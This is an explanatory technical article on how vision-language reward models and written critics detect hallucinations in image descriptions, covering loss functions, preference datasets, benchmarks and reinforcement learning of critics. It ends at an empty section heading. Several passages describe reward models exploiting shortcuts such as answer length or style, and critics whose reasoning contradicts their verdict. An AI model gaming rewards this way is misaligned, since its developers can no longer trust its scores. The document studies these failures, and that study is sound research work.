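# How well vision-language reward models detect hallucinated content

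## Reward models, visual hallucination and preference pairs

A vision-language reward model is an AI model that takes an image, a question about it and one or more answers, and returns either a score for an answer or a judgment of which of two answers is better. Developers use these ratings to compare models, to choose which of several draft answers to show a user, and to train other models. The ratings help only if they depend on what the image shows. A reward model can fail by giving a high rating to an answer that contains a hallucination, meaning a description of something not in the image. In published tests, how often reward models detect hallucinations varies widely with the model, the test set and the training data.

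### How a vision-language model handles a picture

Reward models of this kind start out as vision-language models, which are language models that accept images as well as text. In the introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts*, Vo (2026) divides these models into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. The encoder commonly cuts the image into small squares, such as 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each one into a list of numbers called a visual token. The text is also split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

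*When Semantics Mislead Vision* (Liu, Shu and colleagues, 2025) explains that most current models follow the simple design of LLaVA, an open model family. A small network connects the image encoder to the language model, which receives the visual and text tokens as one sequence. The language model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. The visual tokens influence each probability, but so does everything the model learned from text about which words usually go together, and no step checks the finished sentence against the picture.

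### Hallucination and its kinds

"Hallucination" has a broad and a narrow sense. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses the broad sense, which covers any conflict with the input or with established world knowledge. A model that mistakes a photo of the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids conflicts with world knowledge, because correcting the error takes knowledge of landmarks. The narrow sense matters for judging answers about images, and it defines a hallucination as a statement that the image contradicts or does not support.

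One example will serve throughout. A photograph shows a small train in a park, and the question is what specifics are visible. One answer describes a small train with four red cars. A rival answer gives the train six cars. Both mention the track, the potted plants and the park. The pair comes from Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLaVA-Critic*, a paper about a vision-language model trained to judge answers, and the six cars are a hallucination of count. The same photograph could give rise to other kinds:

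- **Object existence.** The answer mentions a thing that is absent, say a conductor on the platform.
- **Attribute.** The object is there but a property is wrong: the cars are blue.
- **Count.** Six cars instead of four.
- **Position.** The potted plants stand inside the cars and not near the track.
- **Text in the image.** The answer misreports a sign. When Liu and colleagues edited a photographed "MOTEL" sign to read "MMOTEL", the models they tested still answered "MOTEL".

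Hallucinated details tend to sound right because the wrong word is the likelier one, as in the motel case. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, using an image that contains a knife and a plate. Once a certain amount of visual noise is added, the model becomes more likely to predict "fork" than "plate" after "knife and", probably because forks appear alongside such objects in the training data.

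All five kinds are perceptual errors, meaning that a person can check them by looking at the image. *HalluScope* (2026), a scheme for diagnosing hallucinations, separates these from errors in logic, arithmetic or background knowledge. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people correct the answers of one 2023 model. Wrong objects made up 41.2% of the corrections, positions 20.3%, numbers 16.5% and attributes 10.0%.

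Newer models still hallucinate. In the *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), whose questions span several images at once, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025, answered 78.4% and 75.4% of the existence questions correctly but only 49.1% and 57.5% of the counting questions. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) measured higher hallucination rates for GPT-5.2 than for the earlier GPT-5.0 and GPT-5.1. They suspect that longer chains of reasoning leave more room for unsupported claims.

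### What a reward model is for

Formally, a reward model is a function *r* that maps an image, a question and an answer to a number. Some reward models compute this number directly, using an output layer that gives a single score instead of the next word. Others generate a written judgment, usually with reasons.

One use of reward models is ranking. Open-ended questions such as "what is visible in the image?" have no answer key, so several benchmarks pay for a commercial model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4V or GPT-4o, to grade the answers. Xiong and colleagues built LLaVA-Critic partly as a free replacement for these graders.

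Best-of-N selection uses a reward model's ratings while the answering model is in use. In the procedure described in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the answering model generates N answers to the same prompt from different random seeds, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score. How much this helps with hallucination varies. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested it with a score computed from the answering model itself. On a test that checks the objects in a description against a full list of what the photo contains, choosing among 32 answers cut the share of answers with an invented object from 10.5% to 6.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Choosing among 16 left a 12-billion-parameter model unchanged at 4.5%, although human raters found fewer hallucinated answers of other kinds.

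The third job is making training data for preference optimization, a family of methods that adjust a model to favour better answers over worse ones. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes pairs of answers and changes the model's parameters to make the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the model as the reference. In Xiong and colleagues' procedure, the model under training writes several answers to each question, and LLaVA-Critic ranks them by comparing every answer with every other in both orders, so five answers require twenty comparisons. Each answer's total is the sum of the scores it earned against the others, minus the sum of the scores they earned against it. The answers with the highest and lowest totals become the training pair, DPO runs on the pairs, and the cycle repeats with the updated model.

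A reward model's mistakes affect Best-of-N selection and the creation of training pairs differently. If it prefers a description that wrongly gives a train six cars during Best-of-N selection, one user gets a wrong description. If it makes the same mistake while creating training pairs, DPO pushes the model being trained towards miscounting, and that model then generates the next round of answers.

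### Preference pairs and pairwise accuracy

A preference pair consists of one image, one question and two answers, one with the label "chosen" and the other with the label "rejected". Pairs serve as training material for reward models and also as test questions for them. The usual test score is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs on which the reward model puts the chosen answer first:

accuracy = (pairs where *r*(image, question, chosen) > *r*(image, question, rejected)) ÷ (all pairs)

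Random guessing scores 50% on average, so a judge that scores 60% is only 10 points above chance. Scores also vary more on small test sets: over 100 pairs, random guessing scores between roughly 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. A score far below 50% means the judge consistently responds to some feature that goes with the wrong answers.

The train example shows the two ways of judging. In pointwise judging, the judge rates a single answer. It gives the four-car description 85 and praises the correct number of cars. In pairwise judging, the judge sees both descriptions side by side and picks one, here four cars over six. Pairwise judging is easier when the answers give different numbers, because the difference shows the judge what to check in the picture. A single answer that claims six cars gives no such hint. But pairwise judging requires more judgments: ranking 16 answers takes 16 pointwise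 ratings, or 240 pairwise comparisons if every pair appears in both orders. Both orders are often needed because the order of the answers can sway the verdict.

In the same example, both answers describe the train as travelling along the track, although the written comment on the four-car answer points out that it is standing still. The chosen answer therefore also contains an unsupported statement. The "chosen" label marks the better of the two answers, so a reward model trained on such pairs learns from comparisons between imperfect answers.

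### Four ways to make a better and a worse answer

Four public datasets supply many of the preference pairs used to train and test vision-language reward models. LLaVA-Critic was trained partly on VLFeedback and RLHF-V. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of reward models, takes its hallucination pairs from POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V.

*VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) contains answers to 82.4K instructions from a pool of 12 vision-language models, with at least four models answering each instruction. GPT-4V rated every answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical soundness. The answer with the higher average rating in each pair was labeled as preferred, and ties were discarded. An answer can therefore be preferred for its helpfulness despite a lower faithfulness rating.

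For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues had human annotators rewrite only the hallucinated segments of a model's answers to 1.4K prompts, instead of ranking the answers. Annotators corrected 2.65 segments per answer on average. In each preference pair, the original answer is the rejected one and the corrected version is the chosen one. If an answer said a four-car train had six cars, for example, the annotator would change "six" to "four" and leave the rest alone.

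Zhou and colleagues built POVID from 17K existing question-and-answer examples. They kept the original answers as the chosen responses and had GPT-4V create the rejected ones by adding plausible errors: objects that often accompany the real ones, altered relations, and wrong attributes. In one pair, the rejected description of two men in a small boat adds fishing poles that are not in the photograph.

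**RLAIF-V**, a later project also led by Tianyu Yu, gets its labels from an open model, with none from humans or commercial models. One model answers the same question several times with different random seeds, and the open model checks each claim in each answer against the image. In each pair, the answer with fewer rejected claims is the chosen one. A final filter keeps the average length difference between chosen and rejected answers below one word.

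### Why the worse answer matters

A reward model learns whatever separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones, whether or not its makers intended it to. RLHF-V describes the difference between two answers as the sum of three parts: real quality (the only part worth learning), shallow features that happen to go with the label, and random variation in wording.

Suppose a strong model that writes long descriptions correctly reports four cars in an image, and a weak model that writes short ones reports six. A reward model could choose the right description by counting the cars or by preferring the longer text. VLFeedback is open to this confusion because the two answers in a pair often come from different models. GPT-4V rated the answers and was also one of the 12 models that wrote them. It gave its own answers an average of 4.70 out of 5, against 3.95 for the next-highest model.

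Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained a reward model on pairs of captions for the same image, with a person's caption as the chosen answer and a model's as the rejected one. The reward model scored 36% on a general test of reward models, well below chance, and in Best-of-N selection it picked the more hallucinated caption under every condition they tried. To fix this, they made the rejected caption by editing the chosen one, for example by changing "two brown horses beside a red fence" to "two brown horses beside a blue fence". The two captions then have the same author and style and differ only in a fact about the image.

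RLAIF-V's repeated sampling from one model serves the same purpose. After training on the resulting pairs, 10.1% of the model's image descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 25.7% without the matched sampling.

Length can still hint at which answer was chosen when preference pairs are made by editing. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chosen answer is the longer one in 67.8% of pairs in RLHF-V, where annotators changed only the faulty segments, and in 31.5% of pairs in POVID. A rule that always picks the longer answer would therefore appear to detect hallucination fairly well on RLHF-V and very poorly on POVID, without using the images.

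## Reward models that output a single score

A scalar-head reward model is a vision-language model with a reward head, a small layer that outputs one number, in place of the layer that predicts the next word. Developers train it on preference pairs so that the better answer in each pair tends to get the higher number.

### From image and text to one number

Take the photograph of the train, the question about what is visible, and the answer that counts four red cars. The model scores that answer in three steps:

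1. The image, the question and the answer become one sequence of tokens, as in other vision-language models. Developers call the small network that connects the image encoder to the language model the projector.
2. The language model processes the sequence layer by layer. For every token it keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, and each layer updates that list using the token itself and the tokens before it. In Molmo2-4B, a small open model that Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, turned into a reward model, the list has 2,560 entries.
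3. The reward head takes the hidden state at the end of the answer and computes a weighted sum of its entries.

The score is *r* = *w* · *h* + *b*, where *h* is the hidden state, *w* is a list of weights of the same length and *b* is a constant. The model writes no text.

The head is applied to the last token of the answer because only that token can draw on the image, the question and the complete answer. The standard recipe discards the outputs at all other positions in both training and use, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) explains for text models. The head could compute a number after every word, but the training loss doesn't include those numbers.

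### The Bradley-Terry loss

The usual training loss goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. It converts the difference between two scores, the margin, into a probability that the chosen answer is the better one:

P(chosen is better) = σ(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected), where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

loss = −log σ(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected)

Suppose the four-car answer scores 1.3 and the six-car answer 0.9. The margin is 0.4, the probability is about 0.60, and the loss, using the natural logarithm, is about 0.51. Other margins give these values:

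| Margin | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss. The gradient with respect to each pair's score difference is proportional to one minus the probability the model assigns to the correct ranking, so it is about seven times as large for a pair ranked wrongly by two points as for a pair ranked correctly by two points.

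The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and the added amount can differ from one prompt to the next. Li, Fan and colleagues conclude that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts or across versions of a model. This doesn't affect Best-of-N selection, where all the candidates answer the same prompt, but a hallucination detector can't simply reject every answer below a fixed score unless the scores are calibrated first. Low scores may still be informative. Zang and colleagues found that training examples with low scores from their reward model often contained hallucinations or mismatched images, but they support this with selected examples and give no error rate.

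The formula also has no term for why one answer is better, so shortcuts such as length lower the loss too. A head could ignore the train and add 0.01 to the score for each word. If the chosen answer is 40 words longer, the margin is 0.4 and the loss is 0.51, the same as if that margin had come from counting the cars.

### Skywork-VL Reward

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the design in detail in *Skywork-VL Reward*. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and replaced its word-predicting layer with a fully connected layer that reads the final hidden state after the answer's last token.

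They froze the visual encoder's parameters and trained the projector, the language model and the reward head. The encoder therefore produces the same output for the train photograph before and after training. If that output does not clearly encode the number of cars, training on preference data cannot correct it and can only change how the rest of the network uses the visual tokens. Freezing the visual encoder is common. Zang and colleagues also froze the projector, and *Omni-Reward* (2025), which also covers audio, froze both its vision and audio encoders.

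Training had two stages of two passes each over the data. The first used only pairs with images. The second added text-only pairs to improve judgments of reasoning and of text without images, and used a learning rate ten times lower. The training data contained about 190,000 pairs in all.

How those pairs were prepared matters for hallucination. The developers first trained a provisional reward model on about 200,000 filtered pairs and used it to score the data. When a chosen answer scored low, or only slightly above the rejected one, GPT-4o wrote a new chosen answer. This widens the gap in quality, but probably also in style, because the new chosen answer and the old rejected one come from different sources, as chosen and rejected answers often do in VLFeedback.

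Two published examples show how much style can affect the score. In one, both answers to a geometry problem reach the correct result, π/4, but one scores 5.86 and the other −15.5. The published explanation is that the second repeats the word "wait". In the other, both answers correctly name Nigeria as the longest bar in a chart, but they score 7.53 and −10.36 because one repeats itself. Wang, Wang and colleagues take these gaps as evidence that the model distinguishes clear reasoning from rambling. The 21.36-point gap in the geometry example corresponds to a preference probability above 0.999999999. A user who saw only the −15.5 could not tell whether the answer was wordy or wrong.

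### IXC-2.5-Reward and MM-RLHF-Reward

Unlike Skywork-VL Reward, Zang and colleagues' IXC-2.5-Reward computes its score from the average of all the tokens' hidden states. Yang and colleagues later compared averaging with using only the last token in their own model and found almost no difference, with 64.6% against 64.8% accuracy across six tests.

Zang and colleagues also dropped training pairs in which the chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one. They trained chat models with two versions of the reward model, one with this filter and one without. Without it, the chat model's answers grew from 274 to 361 tokens on average, and its scores on open-ended tests went up. They still kept the filter because the judges in those tests, such as GPT-4, tend to favour long answers. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead divided each score by the logarithm of the answer's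 length and saw no improvement.

*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes MM-RLHF-Reward, which adds a scoring head alongside the word-predicting layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model. The model first writes a critique of the answer, and the scoring head then computes a score from the question, the answer and the critique.

The training loss is the sum of two parts. The first trains the model to reproduce critiques, which human annotators wrote as short comments and GPT-4o expanded. The second is the Bradley-Terry loss on the scores. During training, the scoring head receives these reference critiques, so that the model's own poor early critiques do not disrupt its training. After training, the scoring head uses the critiques the model generates.

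Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested each component on 170 pairs from their own dataset. Scoring without critiques gave 75% accuracy. Training on the annotators' short comments gave 79%, and training on the expanded comments gave 85%. When the scoring head received human critiques at test time, accuracy reached 93%. That figure overstates the scoring head's ability, since the people who wrote the critiques also ranked the answers and may have revealed the ranking. Still, the eight-point gap suggests that the model's own critiques limit its accuracy. If a critique wrongly praises "six red cars", the score will probably reflect that mistake. Averaging the scores from several critiques made the results worse, because some of the extra critiques were inaccurate.

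### Scalar designs of 2026

The models above learn from comparisons between answers, but in use they score each answer without seeing the others. Yang and colleagues instead give their model all the candidate answers in one sequence, with a separator between them, and the head computes one score at the end of each answer. The loss falls as the best answer's score rises relative to all the others, and with two answers it is identical to the Bradley-Terry loss.

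With the same training data, joint scoring beat separate scoring by 64.8% to 54.0% on Molmo2-4B, averaged over six tests, but only by 65.1% to 63.0% on Qwen3-VL-4B. On VL-RewardBench, the test with a dedicated hallucination category, the Qwen version did better with separate scoring, 67.4% against 63.6%. Joint scoring is about twice as fast for four answers about an image and up to 3.9 times as fast for four answers about a video, because the model processes the image or video only once. However, a joint score can be influenced by earlier answers but not later ones, so the first answer is scored without any comparison. Yang and colleagues shuffled the answers during training to limit the bias from answer order.

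Training Molmo2-4B with a joint-scoring reward model raised its score on MMHal, a test of hallucination in open-ended answers, from 3.98 to 4.25. Training it with a separate-scoring one raised the score to 4.17, but brought little or no gain on two tests of general answer quality.

Li, Fan and colleagues froze the base model and trained only a linear head on one of its intermediate layers, which leaves very few parameters that could learn a shortcut. *Learning What Matters* (2026) selects several dimensions of quality for each case and combines them to make the single score less opaque.

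### What one number can show about a hallucination

A scalar head needs only one pass through the network per answer and generates no text. When it scores answers separately, their order cannot affect the result, and the scores cannot form a loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Ties are also rare, which Zang and colleagues credit for their model's lead on general questions, where judges that write their verdicts often declared a draw.

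The main weakness of a single score for detecting hallucination is that it covers the whole answer. The train description mentions cars, a track, potted plants and a park, and a lower score does not show which of these is wrong. A developer cannot use the score alone to correct the faulty claim or to check whether the model penalised the right one.

A small error can also leave most of the hidden states unchanged. Suppose two answers are identical except that one says "four" and the other "six", and this word comes 50 tokens before the end of a 1,000-token sequence. Since each token draws only on earlier ones, the first 950 hidden states are the same for both answers. In a model that averages the hidden states, as IXC-2.5-Reward does, the difference in score has to come from the last 50. In a model that reads only the last token, the changed word has to affect that token's hidden state. A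 change of style, by contrast, alters tokens throughout the answer. The network can learn to amplify the effect of a single wrong word, but only if doing so reduces the loss on the training pairs.

### Scalar heads and generative models on the same data

Two teams have each trained reward models that output a single score and reward models that write a verdict, using the same base model and preference pairs for both, which allows a direct comparison. Zhang, Yang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and about 200,000 pairs. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used two sizes of InternVL3.5. The table gives accuracy on the hallucination category of VL-RewardBench.

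| Source | Base model | Scalar head | Generative | Generative with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.4% | 77.2% (verdict only), 72.3% (reasons first) | 85.7% |
| Wang, Huo and colleagues | InternVL3.5-4B | 66.8% | 65.4% | 80.5% |
| Wang, Huo and colleagues | InternVL3.5-8B | 75.6% | 74.5% | 78.2% |

With ordinary training, the scalar head scores 1.1 to 1.4 points higher than the best generative version in all three rows. That gap is too small to matter on a test of 1,250 pairs, only some of which cover hallucination. The generative models score higher than the scalar head after reinforcement learning, which here rewards the model whenever its written verdict matches the label.

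The scalar result in the first row also depends on the head's design. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tried heads of one to five layers on the same test. A single linear layer scored 67.4% on hallucination, two layers with a nonlinear function between them scored 79.7%, and three layers scored 67.2%. The 78.4% in the table appears to come from the two-layer design, since the same figure recurs in later experiments that use it. With a single linear layer, the scalar model would have trailed the verdict-only model by about ten points. Choosing the head by its score on the test also favours the scalar model. Yang and colleagues found that the second layer helped much less, raising the score from 64.0% to 64.8% across their six tests.

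Writing a critique before the score did not help in this comparison, where the MM-RLHF design reached only 66.1%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute this result to the critiques, which GPT-4o wrote in place of human annotators.

The reinforcement-learning gains that Wang, Huo and colleagues report mix the effect of written reasoning with the effect of more data. They first trained their generative model on 400,000 text-only preference examples but did not train a scalar head on the same text. Without the text stage, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 73.4%, below the ordinary generative model.

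Results on familiar data may also not show how scalar and generative reward models compare on new data. *GRAM* (2025) tested text-only reward models and found that scalar models did better on data like their training set, while generative ones did better out-of-distribution. The paper's explanation is that a capable language model overfits easily when its only task is to map an answer to a number.

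## Critics that write out their judgment: LLaVA-Critic and its successors

A generative critic keeps the word-predicting layer that a scalar-head reward model discards. It gives its judgment as text, usually with reasons that a reader can check against the image. The best-known early example is LLaVA-Critic, which Xiong and colleagues at ByteDance and the University of Maryland presented in October 2024.

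### LLaVA-Critic's training data

Xiong and colleagues started from LLaVA-OneVision, an open vision-language model with 7 or 72 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on about 113,000 example judgments of answers, covering 46,000 images. Some examples score a single answer (pointwise) and others compare two (pairwise), so one model can do both.

The pointwise part has 72,782 samples built on 18,915 image-question pairs. The questions come from eight public datasets that range from everyday conversation to medical images, and the answers come largely from the 12 models in VLFeedback. GPT-4o graded each answer and explained the grade, following instructions from seven existing benchmarks. One of these, MMHal-Bench, tests for hallucination in open-ended answers, and about 7,600 samples use its instructions.

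The pairwise part has 40,100 samples, whose labels mostly existed already:

| Source | Pairs | Origin of the label |
|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback, average ratings more than 0.6 apart | 20,000 | GPT-4V's ratings |
| VLFeedback, identical ratings (ties) | 5,000 | GPT-4V's ratings |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 9,400 | People comparing answers |
| RLHF-V | 5,700 | People correcting answers |

GPT-4o then wrote a reason for each label. In these samples it was justifying someone else's conclusion, so a fluent reason is not evidence that GPT-4o would have spotted the error unaided.

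### Score, reason and loss

A pointwise training sample is one sequence: image, question, answer, reference answer (where the instructions call for one), grading criteria, score, reason. A pairwise sample has two answers, and a preference in place of the score. The model reads everything up to the criteria and learns to produce the rest. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy, the same loss that trains language models to predict text:

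loss = −Σ log P(token | everything before it), summed over the tokens of the verdict and the reason

This loss treats a score as a word, so if GPT-4o gave the four-car description of the train an 85, the loss has no term that favors predicting 84 over predicting 20. The verdict also takes up only a few tokens while the explanation takes up dozens, so most of the loss depends on the explanation's wording.

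The grading instructions determine whether the score or the reason comes first. In the train example, the pointwise judgment discusses the four red cars and the potted plants before giving a score of 85, so the discussion can influence the score. The pairwise judgment declares the four-car answer better and then explains why. Because a language model writes from left to right, that explanation cannot have influenced the verdict.

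### Agreement with GPT-4o on hallucination

To test pointwise scoring, Xiong and colleagues collected 14,174 answers from 13 models on seven benchmarks and compared the critic's grades with GPT-4o's. They used the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of grades have a perfect positive linear relation and 0 when they have no linear relation.

| Judge | MMHal-Bench | Average of seven benchmarks |
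|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B, untrained as a judge | 0.433 | 0.364 |
| LLaVA-Critic 7B, 53,000 samples | 0.746 | 0.712 |
| LLaVA-Critic 7B, all samples | 0.748 | 0.732 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B, untrained as a judge | 0.620 | 0.634 |
| LLaVA-Critic 72B | 0.790 | 0.754 |

Part of the gain comes from the trained model using more of the grading scale. The untrained model often gave one MMHal-Bench answer after another a 6. More than doubling the training data then added only 0.002 on MMHal-Bench.

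These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o, not with the image. If GPT-4o misses that an answer miscounts the train cars, a critic that also misses it gets full credit. The test also closely resembles the training. Its questions are new, but GPT-4o is the grader in both, and the training pool included MMHal-Bench's grading instructions. The 13 answering models ranged from GPT-4o down to much weaker systems, so a critic could probably reach a fair correlation by recognising weak models' style.

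Agreement with people is lower. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark of human grades for answers from 14 tests, LLaVA-Critic 7B's correlation with the grades was 0.314, up from 0.151 before training. GPT-4o's was 0.439. The benchmark covers general answer quality, so it is weak evidence of how well the model detects hallucination.

### Pointwise and pairwise critics on VL-RewardBench

Li, Wei and colleagues tested LLaVA-Critic on VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,250 preference pairs. The set is deliberately hard, since it keeps general and hallucination pairs that several small models had all misjudged. They tested the critic both pairwise and pointwise, counting the answer with the higher score as its choice in the pointwise test.

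The pointwise critic reached 52.9% overall, 14.7 points above the untrained LLaVA-OneVision 7B, and the pairwise critic reached 47.4%, 9.2 points above it. The pointwise critic led by 9.1 points on hallucination pairs. The pairwise critic did better on reasoning pairs, with 60.0%.

The pointwise lead on hallucination is surprising, since a side-by-side comparison shows the judge what to check. The training data may explain it, though the experiment does not isolate a cause. LLaVA-Critic saw nearly twice as many pointwise samples as pairwise ones, and thousands of them used instructions written for grading hallucination. About 62% of the pairwise samples carry VLFeedback labels, which also reflect helpfulness and ethics. Pointwise data was also slightly more useful in Xiong and colleagues' own experiments. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, a critic trained only on pointwise samples picked the better of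 two answers 66.4% of the time, against 65.9% for one trained only on pairs and 68.9% for one trained on both.

The VL-RewardBench comparison covers only the items for which Li, Wei and colleagues could extract a score from the pointwise critic's text. The gains imply that the untrained model scored 38.2% on those items. On all 1,250 pairs it scored 29.6% overall, or 36.5% when the three categories count equally, so neither critic's figure is comparable with results on the full benchmark.

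*R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists LLaVA-Critic at 38.3% on hallucination pairs in the complete test, against 20.1% for LLaVA-OneVision 7B. The critic's entry contains an error, since its three category scores average 50.7% but the table gives their average as 44.0%. *Learning What Matters* repeats these figures and lists Skywork-VL Reward, the scalar-head model, at 79.8% on hallucination. Even if the 38.3% is somewhat off, the first widely used written critic was far behind the scalar models of the following year.

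### LLaVA-Critic as a training signal

Xiong and colleagues also used the critic to train other models. They ran three rounds of DPO on LLaVA-OneVision, using the critic's rankings to create the training pairs. They repeated this with other judges in place of the critic and evaluated the resulting models on MMHal-Bench, where higher scores are better.

| Judge that ranked the answers | 7B model | 72B model |
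|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 3.19 | 3.61 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B, untrained as a judge | 3.79 | not reported |
| Reward model from LLaVA-RLHF | 4.01 | 3.67 |
| LLaVA-Critic, same size as the model in training | 3.91 | 3.77 |

For the 7B model, DPO raised the score by 0.72 with the critic as judge and by 0.60 with an untrained judge. Most of the improvement therefore came from the DPO procedure itself, and training the critic on 113,000 judgments added about 0.12.

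At 7B, LLaVA-RLHF's reward model, which learned from human preferences, did even better than the critic on MMHal-Bench, leading by 0.10, but it did not beat the critic on any of the other five benchmarks. At 72B, the critic led on MMHal-Bench by the same margin, so the results are inconsistent about which judge is better at reducing hallucination.

A second experiment started from an older and weaker model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B. With LLaVA-Critic as the judge, its MMHal-Bench score rose from 1.94 to 2.07. RLAIF-V, which checks answers claim by claim, raised it to 3.04 but used more than three times as many prompts. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, the RLAIF-V model fell from 31.1 to 26.7, while the model trained on LLaVA-Critic's rankings rose slightly to 32.2.

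Learning to judge also changed how the critic answers questions. When it answered the questions in MMHal-Bench itself, LLaVA-Critic 7B scored 3.45, compared with 3.19 for the model it was trained from.

### Rewarding the verdict with reinforcement learning

LLaVA-Critic learned by copying explanations that GPT-4o had written. In 2025 several teams switched to reinforcement learning, in which the critic writes its own reasoning and earns a reward when its verdict matches the label. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works as follows:

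1. The critic judges the same pair several times. Random sampling makes the judgments differ, and each consists of reasoning followed by a verdict.
2. A fixed rule gives each judgment a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the judgment's advantage.
4. Training makes the text of judgments with a positive advantage more probable and the text of the others less probable.

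Suppose the critic judges the two train descriptions eight times, choosing the correct four-car answer six times and the six-car answer twice. If a correct verdict earns 2 points and a wrong one 1, the average is 1.75. The advantage is about +0.6 for each correct verdict and −1.7 for each wrong one. If all eight verdicts had agreed, every advantage would be zero and the critic would learn nothing from the pair. Easy pairs are therefore of little use, so teams often reserve the reinforcement stage for hard ones.

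### What earns a reward

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, reused the 40,000 pairs from LLaVA-Critic but threw away GPT-4o's reasons and the grading criteria, so that the critic would have to work out its own way of comparing answers. Their reward has two parts, each worth 1 or 0:

reward = 0.9 × (verdict matches the label) + 0.1 × (output has the required format)

The format rule requires the critic to write its reasoning in a marked section before the verdict. The base model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the team measured overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench after several kinds of training:

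| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, answering directly | 50.7% |
| None, with a prompt that asks for reasoning first | 52.1% |
| Copying LLaVA-Critic's judgments and reasons | 51.6% to 52.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, format reward only | 55.6% |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 56.8% to 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with the full reward | 61.5% |

Training the critic to copy written judgments barely helped. Rewarding it for correct verdicts helped far more, although nearly half of that gain also appeared when it was rewarded for format alone. Scores depend heavily on how a team runs the test. *Learning What Matters* reports 31.9% overall for the same untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 18.8 points lower than the score here. That difference is larger than the 10.8 points that reinforcement learning added.

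In R1-Reward, Zhang, Lu and colleagues began with copying. GPT-4o wrote reasoning for about 200,000 pairs, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned to imitate it. The reinforcement stage then used only pairs on which GPT-4o had needed at least two attempts to reach the labelled verdict, or had failed three times. During this stage the team noticed critics whose reasoning favoured one answer while the verdict named the other. A reward for the verdict alone reinforces that habit whenever the verdict happens to be right. They added a third component, for which an untrained copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B checks whether reasoning and verdict agree:

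reward = verdict × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

Each component is scored 1 or 0. A correct and consistent judgment in the right format earns 2.0, a correct but inconsistent one earns 1.5, and a wrong one earns at most 0.5. The consistency score is multiplied by the verdict score, so the critic gets no extra reward for arguing coherently for the wrong answer.

Training was also unstable because nearly all verdicts are correct late in training. In a batch of 255 correct judgments and one wrong one, the usual normalisation gives the wrong one an advantage of about −16, enough to disrupt the model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues discard advantages more than three standard deviations from the average and limit the size of each update. Without the filter, overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 71.9% to 69.0%. A model trained using a standard algorithm with neither safeguard ended up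 producing garbled text.

*Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces UnifiedReward-Think. It builds on UnifiedReward, a critic that judges both answers about images and generated images (*Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, 2025). In the first of three training stages, the critic learned the format by copying GPT-4o's reasoning on 5,000 comparisons of generated images. It then judged a large mixed collection of pairs and trained further on the judgments it got right. In the third stage, it trained with GRPO on the pairs it got wrong, earning one point for format and one for the verdict. In place of a consistency check, the critic scores each candidate on several dimensions and adds up the scores, which Wang and colleagues expect to tie the verdict to the reasoning.

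Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Matters*, focus on the criteria that a critic writes before it judges. Their critic, Proxy-GRM, lists criteria for the case at hand, assesses both answers against them, and then gives a verdict. A second model, the proxy, receives the criteria and judges the same pair. The critic gains a point if the proxy reaches the labelled verdict and loses one if it does not. It also gains or loses a point for its own verdict and can earn half a point for format.

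With this extra reward, the critic's overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 75.2%, compared with 72.2% without the proxy, a difference of about 38 of the 1,250 pairs. The proxy made almost no difference on two other tests of reward models. Accuracy was 85.6% with it and 85.3% without it on one test, and 82.9% for both versions on the other.

### What the rewards do not check

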